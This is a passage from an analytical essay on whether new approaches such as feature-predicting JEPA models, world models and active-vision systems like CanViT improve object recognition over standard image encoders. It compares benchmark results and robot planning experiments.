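| Yuille's combined models | Partly hidden objects | Photographs of hidden objects | Ahead of standard networks of 2020 |
| Monty | Learning from few views, one object at a time | 77 simulated objects | Level with a pretrained transformer at naming |
| Symmetry beyond shifts | Physics and medical scans | Simulated collisions | Half the error for the same computing power |

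Most of these advantages appeared where data was scarce or there were few objects. The exception is the symmetric network of Brehmer and colleagues, which kept its advantage with unlimited data, but it predicted the motion of simulated objects rather than recognising them.

Lack of investment plausibly explains part of this record. Nobody has spent as much on a capsule network or on Monty as Meta spent on DINOv3, and convolutional networks also owed their 2012 revival to larger scale. That history is a reason to try the alternatives at a larger scale, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. The curves of CLIP and MaMMUT cross as scale increases, so a method that leads on digits or household objects may not keep its lead when trained on a billion photographs.

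The failures that motivated these designs have become less frequent in networks that don't use them. DINOv3 made gains on ObjectNet without explicit parts, poses or three-dimensional shapes, so a successor now has to outperform much stronger networks than those of 2017.

Yuille's combined models would be the easiest to test this way, since they need only an existing encoder and a new final stage. Researchers could attach the same generative model to DINOv3's features and compare it with a linear probe on ObjectNet and on partly hidden objects. If the generative model clearly outperformed the probe on both, the critics would have their first good evidence that explicit parts still help at scale.

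## Successors built on prediction and active looking

Other proposed successors keep deep networks but change what the networks learn from. One group trains them to predict hidden or future parts of a scene, and another builds a picture of the scene from a series of small views. Whether they support or weaken the fourth and fifth premises depends on how well they recognise objects and how much they really change the existing approach.

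### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022, while at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to more than a million hours of internet video. A training step works like this:

1. The program cuts a short clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
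2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into features.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these features and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the features of the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder, the teacher, processes the complete clip and supplies the target features.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

In symbols, with *E* for the encoder, *P* for the predictor and *T* for the teacher, the training error is

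error = | P(E(visible blocks), positions) − T(complete clip) |

averaged over the hidden blocks.

Older methods fill in the missing pixels instead, but many details of a scene are unpredictable, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. If a hidden block contains a leaf that could equally well be on the left or the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error in pixels will produce a blurred leaf in both places. A network that predicts features can correctly predict "leaf" and leave out the position.

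The results so far favour predicting features over predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2, which predicts features, scored about 85% on ImageNet, compared with 71.4% for VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels and has about as many parameters. The two models differ in training data and test procedure, so the choice of what to predict probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Ruling out the trivial answer

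A model trained to predict features can reach zero error with useless features if its encoder and teacher give the same features for every clip. Researchers call this representation collapse. Training a model to fill in pixels avoids this problem because the pixels are fixed in advance.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with the same kind of teacher as DINOv3, a running average of the encoder's earlier weights. After each step, the program updates it:

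new teacher weights = m · old teacher weights + (1 − m) · encoder weights

With *m* = 0.999, for example, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way. The encoder therefore has to match targets that it can't change immediately and that still differ from clip to clip. This works in practice, but nobody has proved that it always will.

Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, removed both the teacher and the predictor. LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), is one of the authors. Their single encoder has to give similar features to a whole clip and to smaller crops from it, and a second term in the training error excludes collapse:

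error = difference between views + 0.02 · deviation from a bell curve

To calculate the second term, the program picks random directions in the space of features and projects the features of a batch of clips onto each one. The projections should follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If all clips had the same features, their projections onto any given direction would all be the same number, which is far from a bell curve.

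*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) lists further variants of JEPA, including VL-JEPA, which predicts text features with a contrastive objective like CLIP's. JEPA is thus a family of training objectives that overlaps with older ones.

### Does it need less data?

Advocates expect JEPA to need less data partly because the network doesn't devote its capacity to unpredictable detail. They also expect a system that has learned from watching to need few labels and few recordings of a robot's own actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA's original version for still images as much more computationally efficient than contrastive methods and methods that fill in missing pixels.

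This approach needs fewer labels and robot recordings, but it uses a million hours of video. That is more than a century of continuous footage, and over a thousand times as much as the children's recordings used to train BabyZWM.

Adding video also brought small gains. When Assran and colleagues enlarged the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, the average score on six classification tests rose by 1.0 point, which removed about 6% of the errors. Selecting better clips from one large YouTube collection raised the average by 1.4 points. The larger set also includes pictures from ImageNet, one of the six tests, and these make up a quarter of the training input. However, the comparison used a network of 300 million parameters and a fairly short training run, and larger networks gained more from the full set. The pattern was much the same with still images.

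### Better at motion, worse at appearance

Siméoni and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with image encoders on two standard video tests, using the same procedure for every model. Something-Something v2 has short clips with labels such as "pushing something from left to right", which deliberately don't name the object. Kinetics-400 covers 400 human activities, many of which can be guessed from a single frame, since a swimming pool suggests swimming. The table gives accuracy in percent.

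| Encoder | Parameters | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 75.4 | 84.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 68.4 | 85.6 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 70.8 | 88.2 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 billion | 70.4 | 88.8 |

V-JEPA 2 makes 16% fewer errors than DINOv3 on the motion test but a third more on the appearance test, Kinetics-400. DINOv3's larger size accounts for part of its lead on appearance. DINOv2, which is about as large as V-JEPA 2, leads it by only 1.3 points on the same test.

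V-JEPA 2 beats DINOv2 on motion, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the test procedure. On Something-Something v2, Assran and colleagues measured 50.7% for DINOv2, almost 18 points less than Siméoni and colleagues did. V-JEPA 2's lead is about 25 points by Assran's figures and 7 by Siméoni's.

The appearance results matter more for recognising objects, and the ImageNet results are consistent with them. In tests by Assran and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6%, or 85.1% with larger images, while DINOv2 scored 86.1%, the Perception Encoder 87.6% and SigLIP 2 88.0%. The first V-JEPA scored 80.0%, so video encoders are catching up.

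In another test, V-JEPA 2 had to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, with the verb and the noun scored separately. It beat the previous best system by 8.0 points on verbs but by only 2.9 on nouns. In one failure that Assran and colleagues show, it predicted sensible actions but did not recognize the object as a packet of tea.

Video could still help with object recognition because a camera moving around a chair shows it from many angles, and networks need such views to handle the odd viewpoints in ObjectNet. But the six classification tests for V-JEPA 2 don't include ObjectNet, and ImageNet's ordinary views would hardly show such a benefit.

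### The versions of 2026

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective to include errors on the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, and applied it at several layers of the encoder, to improve local detail for tasks such as estimating depth. Accuracy on Something-Something v2 rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%, which suggests that motion scores are also levelling off. *UniJEPA* (2026) trains one model to predict both still images and video, which earlier versions had treated separately.

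LeVJEPA mainly reduces the computing power needed for training. It discards 95% of the blocks at random as it trains, which saved computation and also improved the features. In one set of experiments, ImageNet accuracy was 33.9% with all the blocks and 47.6% with a twentieth of them. These scores are low because the networks trained on a small collection of videos. For the same number of passes through the same data, LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with a sixth to a twentieth of the computing power.

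Kuhn and colleagues also compared learning from video with learning from images by training DINOv2 on single frames from the same videos, with the same computing power. LeVJEPA came close to DINOv2 on appearance and nearly doubled its accuracy on motion. Learning from video therefore added a skill that still images can't teach, but it did not improve object recognition.

### What Li and LeCun mean by a world model

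V-JEPA 2 is also an attempt at a world model, a term with several meanings. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes two of the idea's best-known advocates. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet and later founded World Labs, describes a model that learns "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface, how objects respond to force, and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has recorded. LeCun uses the term for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

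Neither definition requires the model to name anything, but they call for different tests. Under Li's definition, a model should be able to produce the unseen view of the garden, while under LeCun's it can ignore most of the garden if the agent only wants to open the gate. Li's definition is closer to the causal three-dimensional models that Yuille and Liu wanted.

The reasons for the move towards world models in 2025 and 2026 also have little to do with object recognition. Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found the start-up Overworld, told the Associated Press that fundamental research on such models was essentially over and only applications remained. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug, which takes knowledge of geometry, motion and contact. World models appeal commercially for use in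 robots and in video games whose scenes adapt to the player. In mid-2026, most of the money was still going to chatbot developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which investors were committing trillions of dollars.

So the movement is a reaction to the limits of language models. It isn't evidence that image encoders have stopped improving, although people sometimes present it as a judgment on deep learning as a whole.

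### Planning with 62 hours of robot video

The strongest results for JEPA come from robotics. Assran and colleagues kept the V-JEPA 2 encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and the arm's recorded movements. The predictor estimates the features of the next image from the current image and a possible movement.

To act, the system receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. It tries out many possible sequences of movements in the predictor and looks for the one that minimises

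distance = | predicted features after the movements − features of the goal picture |

The arm carries out the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The group tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. The comparison system, Octo, learns to imitate recorded movements and had trained on more than a million recordings, compared with about 23,000 for the new predictor. The table gives success rates in percent.

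| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

This supports the claim that watching video reduces the need for robot recordings. Predicting features was also far more practical than generating pictures. Planning each movement took 16 seconds with feature prediction and four minutes with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Robots using Cosmos never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Cosmos could try only a tenth as many sequences in each round.

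But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand until one worked, and for the longer tasks they supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. V-JEPA 2.1 later raised the success rate for grasping by 20 points.

None of this requires recognition in the usual sense. The arm can move a cup to match a picture without linking those features to the word "cup", and the experiments don't test whether it can pick out a cup of a kind it has never seen from a crowded shelf. They can therefore show that JEPA is a better basis for robots without showing whether it is better for naming objects.

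### Choosing where to look

An ordinary encoder processes the whole image at once, at the same resolution everywhere. People move their eyes and see sharply only where they look. Active vision imitates this with a series of small views, or glimpses, and ideally the system chooses where each one falls. Early systems, from 2014 on, mostly read digits. In 2019 a system called Saccader reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet.

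*CanViT* (March 2026) describes a more general system from McGill University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Each glimpse is a crop of any size from anywhere in the image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The system keeps a canvas, a grid of features in which each cell stands for a fixed part of the scene. A vision transformer reads from the canvas to interpret each glimpse in context, then writes its results back, so the canvas accumulates a description of the whole scene. Monty also collects evidence from a moving sensor, but it stores surfaces in explicit three-dimensional coordinates, while the canvas is flat and holds learned features.

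CanViT was trained to reproduce, from random glimpses alone, the features that a DINOv3 network with 86 million parameters computes from the full image. Training used a billion glimpses from 13.2 million images and took 166 hours on a single H100 processor. The table compares CanViT's ImageNet accuracy and computation with those of other systems. "Frozen" marks linear-probe results, and "retrained" marks results after training the whole network on ImageNet's labels.

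| System | Glimpses | Operations per image, in billions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanViT, retrained | 1 | 15 | 80.6% |
| CanViT, retrained | 5 | 77 | 84.4% |
| CanViT, retrained | 16 | 248 | 84.5% |
| CanViT, frozen | 5 | 77 | 80.8% |
| AdaptiveNN (2025) | 5 | 14 | 82.3% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S, frozen | whole image | 64 | 81.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B (the teacher), frozen | whole image | 215 | 85.0% |

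With five glimpses, the retrained CanViT comes within a point of its teacher's accuracy using about a third of the operations. This comparison favors CanViT because the teacher was frozen. When both are frozen, CanViT is more than four points behind. In that setting, the smallest DINOv3 student, which processes the whole image with a smaller network, is slightly more accurate than CanViT and uses fewer operations. AdaptiveNN, an earlier active system built for classification, also reaches similar accuracy with far less computation.

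On ImageNet, CanViT took its glimpses in a fixed order regardless of what it had seen, starting with the whole image, then its four quarters, then sixteen smaller tiles. After 21 glimpses, this order and an overview followed by random crops gave almost the same accuracy, 84.4% to 84.5%. Starting with the small tiles and ending with the overview gave 82.4%. For naming the main object in a photograph, seeing the overview first evidently matters more than deciding where to look next.

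The method does better at segmentation, where every part of the scene counts. From one glimpse of the whole scene, the frozen CanViT scored 38.5 on a standard test, while its teacher scored 31.0 with a similar number of operations. CanViT's best score was 45.9, after 21 glimpses and with a finer canvas, but the teacher scores 47.2 on the full image with less than half as many operations. Training a small network to choose the glimpses raised the score after five glimpses by only about 0.3 points. In a preliminary test of detection on COCO, average precision rose from 19.3 after one glimpse to 32.4 after 21, about half the score of the best detectors.

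Active vision should be most useful for very large images, because the computation needed by a transformer that compares every patch with every other rises steeply with image size. On a single processor core, the teacher took 13 seconds to process an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while CanViT took half a second per glimpse and produced an equally fine output. This would save a lot of time if a few glimpses were enough to find a small object in an aerial photograph, but most of the saving would disappear if the system had to search everywhere.

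CanViT doesn't show that active looking reduces the need for training data either. It was trained on 13.2 million images, less than a hundredth as many as DINOv3, but it learned its features from a teacher model that depended on the larger set.

### New objectives within deep learning

CanViT changes the architecture, the input and the training target. Its canvas adds some structure to the representation, since each cell belongs to a fixed place in the scene, but it contains no explicit parts, poses or shapes. The network still learns by backpropagation, with DINOv3 features as its target. On the three levels of change, CanViT is mostly a new objective with a new architecture. Its developers apparently see it similarly, since they write that it "applies the foundation model playbook to active vision".

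JEPA belongs to the same middle level. V-JEPA 2 consists of standard vision transformers trained by backpropagation. *World Models* describes a deeper break, a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, and many advocates consider generating words and pixels the real dead end. This distinction fairly describes how V-JEPA 2 differs from a video generator, but the leading image encoders don't generate pixels either, so this change had already happened in recognition.

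The advocates have a better argument when they point to the planner. It tries out actions in a learned model and searches for the best one, which is more than applying a trained network once, and one could reasonably call that a new foundation for robots. But image classification with V-JEPA 2 works as it would with DINOv3, by applying a trained classifier to the encoder's features, and involves no search.

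World models in Li's sense are harder to classify. One that stored explicit three-dimensional shapes and used them to name objects would belong to the deepest level, but a network that learned the statistics of space from video would not.

Neither JEPA nor CanViT supports the fifth premise for object recognition, since both are forms of deep learning and neither has outperformed the best image encoders. They are only weak evidence against the fourth. A new objective clearly improved motion recognition, but these experiments did not test rare objects or unusual viewpoints, where the critics' case is strongest.
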